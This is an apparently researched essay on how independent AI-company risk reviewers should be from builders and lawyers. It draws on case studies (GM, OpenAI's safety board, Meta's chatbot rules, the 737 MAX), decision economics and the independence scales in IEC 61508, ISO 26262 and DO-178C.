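Privilege is useful because an engineer who expects every word to appear in court may tell the lawyer nothing. A company can keep most of that benefit by putting the test results and the risk reviewer's findings in the ordinary record, and the lawyer's opinion on what they mean for liability in a separate, privileged memo.

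### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position on the road, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor hired by GM to investigate, reported to the board that GM staff had known about trouble with the switch for more than a decade. Engineers had treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers, partly because they didn't realise that it turned off the airbags.

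GM's lawyers saw the crash claims. From 2010, outside lawyers warned them that juries might award punitive damages, and the in-house lawyers settled the cases. Some of them pressed the engineers to investigate in 2011, but the investigation dragged on for more than two years. According to Valukas, the general counsel didn't learn of the defect until February 2014. Only settlements of $5 million or more needed the general counsel's approval, so a claim could point to a deadly fault and still be too small to reach the top of the legal department.

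Some employees told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. That belief was harmful even if no lawyer ever gave the instruction. A 2008 GM presentation, which the US road safety regulator later made public, advised staff to write "issue" instead of "problem" and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". As a result, an engineer searching the files for defects would have found fewer of them.

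Lawyers working against GM also helped to expose the fault. An engineer hired for a dead driver's family discovered that GM had changed a part in the switch without changing the part number. Valukas's inquiry had a weakness too, because his law firm had worked for GM before. Some senators doubted the inquiry's conclusion that top executives hadn't known about the fault.

An AI company's legal department could repeat the mistake by settling with customers one at a time without telling the risk reviewers why the customers complained. The department can keep the terms of a settlement secret and still tell the reviewers what the agent did.

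### Should compliance report to the general counsel?

American hospitals have argued about a similar separation for decades. A hospital's compliance officer checks that the hospital follows the rules, such as the ban on billing for treatment it never gave. In guidance in the Federal Register (1998), the US health department's inspector general saw "some risk" in having this officer report to the general counsel or the head of finance. The inspector general argued that a separate officer helps keep legal reviews and financial analyses objective and creates checks and balances, but recommended the separation only where a hospital's size and structure made it feasible.

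The inspector general's 2023 guidance is firmer, though voluntary. *New OIG Guidance* (Shirley, 2023) reports that the compliance officer should not lead or report to the legal or finance department, give legal advice, or supervise anyone who does. The officer should report directly to the chief executive or the board. A general counsel defends the company against accusations, while a compliance officer looks for grounds for them, so a general counsel who supervises the compliance officer may soften the officer's reports or have them treated as privileged.

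*Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel* reports that lawyers oversee the compliance officer in 15% of organisations. Shirley, a chief compliance officer, has the impression that most companies outside healthcare combine the two roles in some way.

The main argument for combining the general counsel and compliance officer roles is legal privilege. FindLaw's *OIG Issues Guidelines for Hospital Compliance Programs* describes the 1998 suggestion to separate them as one of the most controversial in the guidelines, because compliance work done outside the legal department would lose that protection. A hospital that expects its own audits to be used against it may carry out fewer of them. The two roles also have complementary strengths. Peregrine and Buchman's *Managing the General Counsel/Compliance Officer Relationship* credits compliance officers with expertise in billing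 and internal controls, which a general counsel may lack. The general counsel often has a rank and a place in board meetings that a separate compliance officer in a small company wouldn't have. *New Board Compliance Guidance Prompts General Counsel Focus*, from Peregrine and Buchman's law firm, McDermott, also points out that no law forbids combining the roles.

Many of the arguments for combining the legal and compliance roles come from lawyers, and many of those against come from compliance officers, so both sides have a professional interest. The case for separation looks stronger for AI companies than for hospitals, because a compliance officer at least works with legal rules, whereas whether a model can break into a network isn't a legal question. A start-up that can't afford another department could have its general counsel handle the risk reviewer's pay and paperwork while the reviewer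 sends findings straight to the board.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, has testified that chief executive Sam Altman told her the legal department had said one model didn't need the board's review. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the *New Yorker*. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Threat of Perjury*. Ratnam (2026) reports in *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk* that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and that his account didn't match Altman's.

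The court saw this testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026), so she wasn't simply hostile to him. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the case was about OpenAI's shift from its original non-profit form, so the verdict doesn't settle what the lawyers had said about the model.

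Even if the lawyers had said what Altman reportedly claimed, it would have been a poor reason to skip the review. They might have meant, for example, that the agreement with Microsoft didn't require a review for an update to an existing model. That reading of the contract wouldn't show whether the update had made the model more dangerous. Murati sensibly asked the lawyer directly. A company could make this routine by having its lawyers send such opinions to the safety board in writing, so that no executive has to relay them.

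In an earlier case, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the joint board had evaluated it. Windows Central, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, describes this as a major breach of confidence. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the test. He also told them that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

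Semafor reported in 2023 that Microsoft hadn't at first disclosed the India test. In 2024 Microsoft told the *New York Times* that the test hadn't involved GPT-4, then corrected itself and confirmed that the test had used an early version without the board's prior approval. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the model posed no great risk but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also reports that, under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's company xAI. That comparison, even if true, doesn't explain why the board's review came too late.

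### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved rules that allowed the company's chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, according to an internal document that Reuters revealed in August 2025. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", is more than 200 pages long and told staff and contractors what the chatbots could acceptably say. Global News carries the Reuters report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

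Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. If Stone is right, several departments signed a document that contradicted company policy on child safety. A signature on a 200-page document is weak evidence that anyone considered a particular line in it. A letter from Senator Edward J. Markey's office presents the late correction as proof that Meta has no regard for child safety, though carelessness could also explain it.

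Other parts of the document look like the work of people thinking about liability, though this is only a guess, because nobody outside Meta knows what its lawyers were asked to judge. The chatbot couldn't give definitive legal, medical or financial advice with words such as "I recommend". It could write that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, provided it added that this was untrue. That disclaimer may help in a libel case, but it does little for the person described once others share the story without it. The law was also unsettled, and a lawyer's failure to object shows very little where the law has no answer. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Reuters that producing troubling material is clearly different, morally and technically, from letting users post it, but that "legally we don't have the answers yet".

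Some of Meta's safety staff had objected much earlier. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against the company. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create romantic chatbots that portray minors was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Newsmax's longer version of the story, *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026), quotes notes of a February meeting at which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg reportedly wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but managers refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

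Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". He said the documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots shouldn't be available to younger users and that adults shouldn't be able to create romantic chatbots that portray minors. One of the messages supports Stone on both points, and the filing quotes nothing Zuckerberg wrote. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that in January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until parental controls were ready.

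On parental controls, at least, Meta's safety staff could apparently only advise. Meta had approvals on file from several departments, but none required anyone to answer Sinha's objection.

### What a legal reviewer may block

These cases suggest giving the legal reviewer a veto over legal questions and no power over findings about danger:

| Matter | Legal reviewer's power |
|---|---|
| The launch would clearly break the law | Block it |
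| The launch would break a contract or a published safety commitment | Block it until the company complies or properly changes the commitment |
| The law is unclear, or the launch is lawful but could bring lawsuits | Advise on the likely outcome and cost |
| Whether the evidence supports a risk claim | None |
| Whether staff write down a hazard | Correct inaccurate wording, but never stop the record |
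| What the company publishes about the risks | Remove passages, with the reason on file |

The last power is the easiest to abuse, so the risk reviewer should check that the shortened text doesn't give a false impression.

Most conflicts between the two reviews are then simple to resolve. If the lawyer finds the launch lawful but the risk reviewer finds the evidence too weak, the risk claim remains unsupported, and the accountable owner can't use the legal opinion to support it. If the risk reviewer is satisfied but the lawyer finds a clear breach of the law, the launch stops, because an executive may accept a risk for the company but has no authority to let it break the law.

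The decision is harder when the safeguard itself may be illegal. Suppose the risk reviewer thinks the invoice agent is safe only if the company scans customers' emails for signs of fraud, but the lawyer thinks this breaks privacy law. Neither can overrule the other, so the launch should wait until the builders find a safeguard that satisfies both, perhaps one that examines only payments. If the law is merely unclear, the accountable owner can decide. If either reviewer then objects, the decision should go up a level, as at NASA, and the superior should read both opinions in full instead of an executive's summary.

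Reviewers may also disagree about whether a safety review is necessary, as in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. A lawyer can say whether a contract or a law requires one, but the safety reviewers should decide whether to do one. An unnecessary review delays the company somewhat, but if a lawyer wrongly waives a review, nobody may look for the danger until customers are using the model.

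## How harm, uncertainty and irreversibility change the separation needed

Making a reviewer more separate from the builders costs a company money, takes time and sometimes stops a good product. Whether the separation is worthwhile depends on how much harm the reviewer is likely to prevent, which the company can estimate roughly from four numbers.

### What a more separate reviewer is worth

Let p be the probability that a release has a serious fault, and L the harm the fault would cause if nobody corrected it. Once people discover the fault, they can undo a share r of the harm, for example by refunding customers. Let d be the amount by which a more separate reviewer lowers the chance of missing the fault. On average, the reviewer then prevents harm worth:

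p × L × (1 − r) × d

Two dissimilar reviewers who each miss 20% of faults might together miss only 5%, so adding the second gives a d of 0.15. With that value, and invented figures for everything else, the results are:

| Decision | p | L | r | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New greeting for a chatbot | 0.05 | $100,000 | 0.9 | $75 |
| Agent that spends customers' money | 0.05 | $20 million | 0.5 | $75,000 |
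| Powerful model on the company's servers | 0.01 | $10 billion | 0.8 | $3 million |
| The same model as downloadable weights | 0.01 | $10 billion | 0 | $15 million |

Publishing the weights makes the review five times as valuable, only because nobody can recall them. In practice, p and L would probably rise too, since people who download the model can remove its safeguards.

The company has to weigh this benefit against the reviewers' time, the delay, and the chance that a reviewer blocks a sound release. Suppose the reviewers' time for the agent costs $20,000 and a week's delay costs $30,000. An extra 2% chance of blocking a sound launch worth $1 million adds about $19,000. The total is $69,000, so the review is just worth doing, but it wouldn't be if it took two weeks. Reviewing the greeting isn't worth an hour of a colleague's time. A $5 million outside review would be worth it if the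 model's weights were downloadable, but not if the same model ran on the company's servers.

L has to include harm to everyone. If the company would bear only 2% of the damage from the published weights, the review is worth $300,000 to the company and $15 million to society, so the company has a reason to skip it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find the same problem in a model of a whole economy. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt a risky technology too fast, and may adopt it in the wrong sectors. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

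However, L should include only the harm that this release adds. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of publishing weights, includes a separate penalty for irreversibility but also accounts for people who get a similar model elsewhere. If an equally dangerous model is already free to download, publishing another may add little harm. Wrongly blocking the weights can also do considerable harm, because in the paper's illustrative figures a tightly controlled system has only 18% of an open one's reach among defenders.

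Builders who find review too slow can often raise r instead. If the agent held each payment for 48 hours, customers could cancel more of the wrong ones. With r at 0.8, the separate review would be worth only $30,000, less than it costs. But a refund or cancellation helps only if somebody notices the fault, and some harm is permanent even when the decision can be reversed. For example, an airline can ground a dangerous aircraft, but it can't bring back passengers who have already died in it.

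### What extra vetoes cost

The benefits lost by blocking a release are easy to overlook because nobody sees what the product would have achieved. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations where two reviewers must both approve a project with those where either can approve it alone. If each reviewer independently approves a given project with probability a, it gets both approvals with probability a² and at least one with probability a(2 − a). Requiring both therefore stops more bad projects and more good ones, however anyone defines good and bad.

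The table below applies this to reviewers who can each veto a release, assuming that each blocks 5% of sound releases and passes 20% of faulty ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Reviewers with a veto | Sound releases blocked | Faulty releases passed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 20% |
| Two | 10% | 4% |
| Three | 14% | 0.8% |

If 5% of releases are faulty, the second veto blocks about six sound releases for each extra faulty one it stops, and the third blocks about 27. So a third veto is worthwhile only if passing a faulty release does at least 27 times as much harm as blocking a sound one. If the reviewers tend to miss the same faults, the extra vetoes block even more sound releases for each faulty one they stop.

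For the powerful model, where only 1% of releases are faulty, a third veto blocks about 140 sound releases for each extra faulty one it stops. Nobody can take back released weights, so the harm from a faulty release is permanent. If that harm is $10 billion, the third veto is still worth adding as long as a wrong refusal costs less than about $70 million. It could well cost less than that, because builders can usually return a few weeks later with better tests.

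Sah and Stiglitz also offer a simpler way to choose an approval rule. The rule matters only when reviewers disagree, so a company can ask whether releases that divide its reviewers are worth making on average. For chatbot greetings they probably are, and one approval is enough. For published model weights, a single serious objection should normally stop the release.

These calculations assume that reviewers don't change their standards. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a reviewer whose approval is enough sets a higher bar than one who knows that a colleague must also approve. Three vetoes might then block fewer than 14% of sound releases, but let through more faulty ones. In one example with equal gains and losses, letting either reviewer approve a project worked better than requiring both when bad projects outnumbered good ones, the opposite of their result with fixed standards. The loss from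 an AI disaster would be larger than the gain from a sound release, so the example is a weak argument against vetoes for the most dangerous releases.

For a release that nobody can undo, requiring every reviewer to approve is safer than letting any reviewer veto. The two rules give the same result when every reviewer replies, but if one is too busy to reply, the release goes ahead under the veto rule and is held up under the approval rule.

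*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) notes that even very fallible people could together decide perfectly if they did better than chance and were organized well. In theory, then, a company could avoid nearly all mistakes by hiring enough reviewers, but the cost is the obstacle.

### The value of waiting

Delay has drawbacks, but it can be useful before an irreversible choice. Arrow and Fisher developed this idea for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did the economist Claude Henry in the same year. The owner of wild land can develop it later but can't restore it once it is developed. An owner who expects to learn more therefore has a reason to wait, even if developing now looks profitable on average.

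Publishing a model's weights is a similar choice. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and publishing it would bring society $200 million if it is harmless but cost society $1 billion if it is dangerous. Publishing now is worth $80 million on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours it. Waiting a year would lose $40 million of the benefit. But if the company finds out during that year whether the model is dangerous, it will publish only if the model is harmless, and waiting is worth $144 million on average (0.9 × $160 million).

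Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, measures the benefit of waiting by comparing a choice made after learning with a choice based on today's averages:

option value = E[max(publish, keep)] − max(E[publish], E[keep])

E is the expected value, and both terms refer to the decision a year from now. A company that waited and learned nothing would publish anyway, for an average of $44 million, so the option value is $144 million − $44 million = $100 million. This is more than the $36 million that the delay costs on average. The option value is zero if the company learns nothing while it waits, but it is never negative, and it doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk.

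Henry's result implies that someone who expects more information later will take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996, *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*) found strong support for this in a laboratory, so people seem to grasp the idea.

A separate review is one way to learn before committing. Because d already includes whatever the reviewer finds during the delay, a company shouldn't count that benefit again. Waiting has additional value only if information also comes from other sources, such as reports of how criminals use a similar model.

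Acemoglu and Lensman apply the same reasoning to AI. In their model, an industry should adopt a new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster multiplied by the probability that the industry can't switch back. If switching back were always possible, each industry should adopt the technology as soon as it beats the old one. Otherwise, adoption should start slowly and speed up as time passes without a disaster. If the potential damage is large, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because its harm grows with its abilities and a short delay gives up little compared with the gains to come.

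Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects that some harms can be discovered only through use. If so, society learns nothing about those harms by waiting, and faster adoption can be the more careful policy.

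This example uses invented numbers and is based on Gans's two-period model. A tool brings $10 million a year but has a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does $50 million of damage a year. If it is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first year equals the share of potential users who adopt it.

| Adoption in the first year | Average value over two years if users can drop the tool | Average value if they can't |
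|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Half | $4 million | $2 million |
| Full | $8 million | $0 |

People should adopt a reversible tool at once, but an irreversible one only partly at first. For a change to a chatbot, a company may learn more from a quick launch with good monitoring than from a month of review. For a powerful model, the company can first offer access on its own servers and watch real use before deciding whether to publish the weights.

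*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, treats such a trial as a middle course between committing and waiting. It also cites earlier research warning that a later choice is a real option only if the company can refuse, has limited its possible losses, and will make a meaningful decision at the end. A trial of the invoice agent doesn't meet these conditions if the sales team has already promised customers the full version.

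Precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD points out that money spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, is hard to recover. An AI company has the same problem if it builds an expensive test centre before it knows which tests it needs.

### Who grades the decision

These calculations depend on p, L and r, which nobody knows well for a new AI system. The builders usually estimate them, but builders who haven't noticed a fault will also think the release is low-risk. If the agent's builders put p at 0.005 and L at $5 million, a separate review seems worth $1,875 instead of $75,000, so the company skips it. The grade therefore needs an independent check, as it would under the Pentagon's ladder.

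Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen without one. Its new MCAS software could automatically push the nose down if a single sensor reported that it was too high. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, certain failures count as "catastrophic", and require special safeguards, if pilots need at least 10 seconds to counter them. Boeing decided that pilots would react to an MCAS fault within 4 seconds, which helped to put the fault in the less severe "major" category. The company didn't tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about early simulator trials that had raised doubts about pilots' reactions.

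Boeing presented its MCAS software to the FAA as a change to an existing system. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of a US House committee, describes how Boeing later gave the software more power without updating some of the documents it had given the FAA. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could cause trouble, but the company kept the design. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from such a sensor set off MCAS in two crashes that killed 346 people.

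The House committee's staff think that if the FAA had understood MCAS better, it would probably have classed it as safety-critical and examined it much more closely. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. It also found that the arrangement under which Boeing's staff did work for the FAA didn't ensure they were independent enough. The low rating made a closer examination less likely, though such an examination might still have missed the fault.

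Even a careful builder's best guess can be too low. Suppose the builders of the powerful model think p is 1%, but there is a one in five chance that they have misunderstood the model and p is really 10%. The average is then 2.8%, and review of the model on the company's servers is worth $8.4 million instead of $3 million. A reviewer who checks the grade should therefore ask how wrong the estimate could be, and in which direction.

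Some dangers are never estimated. Most of the twelve company policies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

Uncertainty doesn't justify unlimited caution. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied goods whose use may cause damage later, and found that the prospect of better science justifies cutting back early only if people's "prudence", roughly how much they set aside when the future looks uncertain, is more than twice their aversion to risk. They call such conditions quite restrictive but plausible. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to send every decision to an outside reviewer, though it does justify having a second person spend an hour on the grade, and again whenever the system gains new powers, as MCAS did.

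### Harms too large for a price

If a fault could end civilisation, any finite figure for L is arbitrary, and an infinite one would rule out every release with even the slightest risk. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a 2023 model by the economist Chad Jones in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. Whether people should use the AI depends crucially on how averse they are to risk and whether there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make them, neither of which a safety test can determine.

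For such harms, a company could set a maximum probability in advance and let a separate reviewer judge whether the evidence shows that the risk is below it. The company then couldn't use profit to justify a failure to meet the limit. But the evidence is hard to get. If a model passes all of 3,000 tests, we can be 95% confident only that it would fail fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such tests. Showing a failure rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million tests, all of them close to real conditions.

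The reviewer would therefore have to rely mostly on arguments about why the disaster can't happen, and builders are badly placed to judge their own arguments. Stelling and colleagues point out that irreversible or global harms also leave little chance to learn from accidents, which is how older industries improved. Opponents of strict limits can reply that a limit nobody can prove they have met is in effect a ban, which has its own drawbacks. That's a reason for someone other than the reviewer to set the limit, openly and before the tests.

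### Fixes that can't wait

If thieves are stealing $50,000 a day through the invoice agent, they will take another $350,000 during a week-long review of the repair, far more than the review is likely to save. Often the company can switch the agent off, which stops the thefts and gives reviewers time to work. If customers depend on the agent too much to switch it off, an on-call reviewer can check the repair within the hour. The company can then install the repair, keeping the ability to undo it, and finish the review within days.

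Builders may start calling ordinary updates emergencies, so someone outside the team should confirm each emergency. Emergency permission should expire unless the full review takes place.

Stopping a system should usually take less approval than starting one. After the first 737 MAX crash, other 737 MAXs kept flying, and 157 people died in the second crash. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. Grounding planes costs airlines a lot of money, but they can put the planes back into service if the alarm was false. The rule needs exceptions where stopping is dangerous, as it might be for a system that doctors use during operations.

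### Small steps that add up

*Real Option AI* (2025), an economic theory of how AI companies time their releases, distinguishes cheap, reversible patches from costlier changes that are harder to undo. Any sensible scale of review would give each patch a light review, but the chance of being able to reverse all of them falls as they accumulate. If a company has a 95% chance of being able to reverse each of 20 patches a year later, and the chances are independent, it has only a 36% chance of being able to reverse all 20.

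People also come to depend on a system. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. Businesses that use the invoice agent may dismiss the staff who used to pay the bills. The company can still switch the agent off, but these businesses may no longer be able to manage without it.

Aviation has had this problem too. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the inspector general found that the FAA's guidance didn't adequately cover new technology in existing models.

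A company can reduce the problem by comparing each version with the last one that had a full review, rather than with the previous version. It can also add up the value of the reviews it has skipped. If reviewing each patch separately would be worth $5,000, no single patch justifies the $69,000 review, but 14 patches together do. Builders may then bundle or split patches to stay under the threshold, so someone else should keep the count.

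### Models that help to build the next one

When a company uses a new model internally to write code and run experiments for its successor, it can switch the model off in minutes, but the successor may keep a flaw that the model introduced. The share of harm that can be undone, r, may therefore be lower than the quick shutdown suggests. If the company could undo 90% of the harm in the first week but only 20% after six months, the harm it can't undo would grow eightfold, from 10% to 80% of the total. A review before the work starts would then be worth correspondingly more than one just before the successor's release.

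A model that speeds up development may also help make AI safer, which is an argument for moving quickly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a developer should set aside a period for learning about safety. In its equations, the hazard at any moment is h(F) × e^(−S), where h(F) depends on the AI's capability F, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained early may lose its value as capabilities advance. Both are reasons to postpone the learning period. But the developer has less protection in the meantime, and the hazard continues during the learning period, when stronger models may make it higher.

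If safety research is equally productive at every stage and its results carry over fully to later models, it is best to do the research before building stronger models. Postponing it can be better only if stronger models would make the research more productive and early results would have lost value by then, and even then the added hazard may be too great. Builders who want to press on because the next model will help with safety are therefore claiming that both conditions hold. They also benefit from pressing on, so someone else should check the claim.

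A company could grade internal use of a model by the harm its successor might do, as well as by what the current model can do inside the company. This would slow the development of every later model, including those that turn out to be safer. It would also be hard to apply, because the reviewer would have to estimate the dangers of a system that doesn't exist yet.

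## How other industries scale independence

Companies seldom have the numbers they need to calculate what a reviewer is worth. Older industries mostly avoid this calculation by using a short table. An engineer uses it to look up how independent of the builders a reviewer must be, given how much harm a failure could do.

### From another person to another organisation

The best-known table of this kind is in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronics that prevent accidents, such as a system that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. An assessor judges whether the system is safe enough. IEC (1997), the text the International Electrotechnical Commission prepared for the first edition, defines three kinds of assessor. An independent person takes no part in the phase of work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is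 separate from the departments responsible for that phase. An independent organisation is separate from the responsible organisations in its management and other resources.

The first part of the standard, also IEC (1997), has two scales with the same four steps:

| Consequence if the system fails | Safety integrity level (SIL) | Minimum separation of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| A: minor injury | 1 | Independent person |
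| B: serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Independent person or department |
| C: several deaths | 3 | Independent department or organisation |
| D: very many deaths | 4 | Independent organisation |

The SIL measures how reliable the safety system has to be. A shutdown system at SIL 1 must fail less than once in every 10 times the plant needs it, and one at SIL 4 less than once in every 10,000. The SIL determines who assesses the safety system's design and construction, and the consequence determines who assesses everything else, including the hazard analysis, installation and operation.

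One system can therefore fall in two rows. If a reactor could kill several people but its pressure very rarely gets too high, the shutdown system may need only SIL 1. Someone from the builders' own department can then assess the shutdown system's design, but the assessor of the hazard analysis must come from outside that department. So, unlike on the Pentagon's ladder, builders can't get a less independent assessor for the hazard analysis by arguing that an accident is unlikely.

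Where the table gives two options, the more distant assessor is more suitable if the company has little experience with similar designs or if the system is complex, new or unstandardised. A company may use a closer assessor than the table recommends, but must write down why. Yokogawa, which sells such assessments, gives the same steps for the current (2010) edition in *Functional Safety Assessments*.

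Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces the Commission's explanation that a skilled internal unit with separate management and resources may count as an independent organisation. But a small firm may have to hire outsiders even when the table requires only an independent person, because all its competent staff have worked on the project.

Assessors must have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment. They also assess the software tools that the builders used, and they must finish before the hazard is present. They then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. According to Nunns, in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain*, after a rejection the project team must act urgently and the assessors then look again. But a rejection is still a recommendation, so a company could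 start the plant anyway unless a regulator, an insurer or a customer insisted on acceptance.

Nunns, who worked for the engineering company ABB, distinguishes this assessment from an audit. An auditor checks that people followed the procedures, while an assessor judges whether the result is safe enough. Assessors should give advice only when it can't compromise their independence, since an assessor who designs a repair will later have to judge it.

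American mining has a stricter version of the scale. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) recommends third-party assessment for SIL 3, its highest level, which covers failures that could threaten someone's life. It also recommends repeating the assessment every six months with equally independent assessors. It lists a lack of service history as one reason for more separation, and every newly trained AI model lacks that history.

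Even experienced firms get the steps wrong. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) reports that many engineers on a training course misunderstood the independence rules, and that many organisations discover late in a project that their assessor is too close to the team. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it benefits from reporting such problems, but the timing problem is plausible because a company that raises its SIL halfway through a project may find that its assessor no longer qualifies.

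### A looser rule for process plants

Oil, gas and chemical plants usually follow IEC 61511, which derives from IEC 61508 but has a much simpler rule on independence. The assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team. Nunns points out that this rule does not depend on the consequences or the SIL.

The way plants get their equipment helps explain the difference. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes how manufacturers often have a third party certify their controllers and software libraries under IEC 61508. The plant's engineers then mostly choose, connect and configure these parts. A more distant assessor has already examined the most difficult work, so the plant's own assessor has less to find.

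There are also practical reasons. Nunns mentions that some companies have too few competent assessors of their own, or are organised in ways that make their departments less independent of one another. A rule requiring a separate department is of little use to a plant where one department employs all the safety engineers.

IEC 61511 compensates partly through the timing of its assessments. Lundteigen describes two of its five assessment stages as mandatory, one before start-up and one repeated during operation, for example every five years. Each assessment typically takes one or two people a few days to prepare and another day or two on site, so it costs little compared with the plant.

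An AI company that builds an invoice agent on another developer's model is in a similar position to the plant. It could reasonably use a reviewer closer to its own team to check its settings if an independent reviewer had already tested the model for the same use. But a general-purpose model has nothing as precise as the manual for a certified pressure sensor, which states the conditions under which the sensor works.

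### Cars, where someone always checks the grade

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which grades each hazard by its severity, how often drivers are in a situation where it matters, and how hard it is for them to avoid harm. Severity scores up to 3 points, exposure up to 4 and difficulty of control up to 3. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the highest automotive safety integrity level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Hazards with lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

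Suppose a fault could make a car brake hard at motorway speed. The fault is rated ASIL D because it could kill people (severity 3), drivers often use motorways (exposure 4), and few drivers could prevent a crash (control 3). If the engineers decide that most drivers could prevent a crash and score control at 2, the rating drops to ASIL C.

The grade determines who carries out the final safety assessment, on a scale from I0 to I3:

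| Level | Meaning | Final assessment |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The company should do the check, and if it does, someone other than the author must do it | ASIL B |
| I1 | The check is compulsory, and someone other than the author must do it | – |
| I2 | As I1, but the checker must also have a different direct superior from the author's team | ASIL C |
| I3 | As I1, but the checker must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product | ASIL D |

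The standard uses I1 for some other checks. No level requires a reviewer from another company, so a carmaker can comply using only its own staff. I3 is still demanding, because it excludes a reviewer whose boss can order the release.

The most useful rule for AI is that someone with I3 independence must review the hazard analysis and its grades, even if the builders gave every hazard the lowest grade. If the engineers scored control at 2 to get an assessor closer to them, a person from outside their department would see that score and could challenge it.

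### Aircraft software, where more of the checks need a second person

DO-178C, the main guidance for software on airliners, scales independence by the number of tasks. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, explain that each program gets a level according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, counts the objectives at each level:

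| Level | Worst effect | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Another common count has three fewer independent objectives at each of levels A to D. On either count, moving from level C to level A adds only nine objectives, but the number that need independence rises by at least 25. Much of the extra protection at level A therefore comes from having someone else do checks that the developers could do themselves at lower levels.

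In aviation, independence means that someone other than the developer of an item verifies it, and a software tool may do some of that work. The verifier can work beside the developer. Quality assurance staff must also have the authority to get faults corrected. The aviation regulator, which must approve the aircraft, is further removed from the developer.

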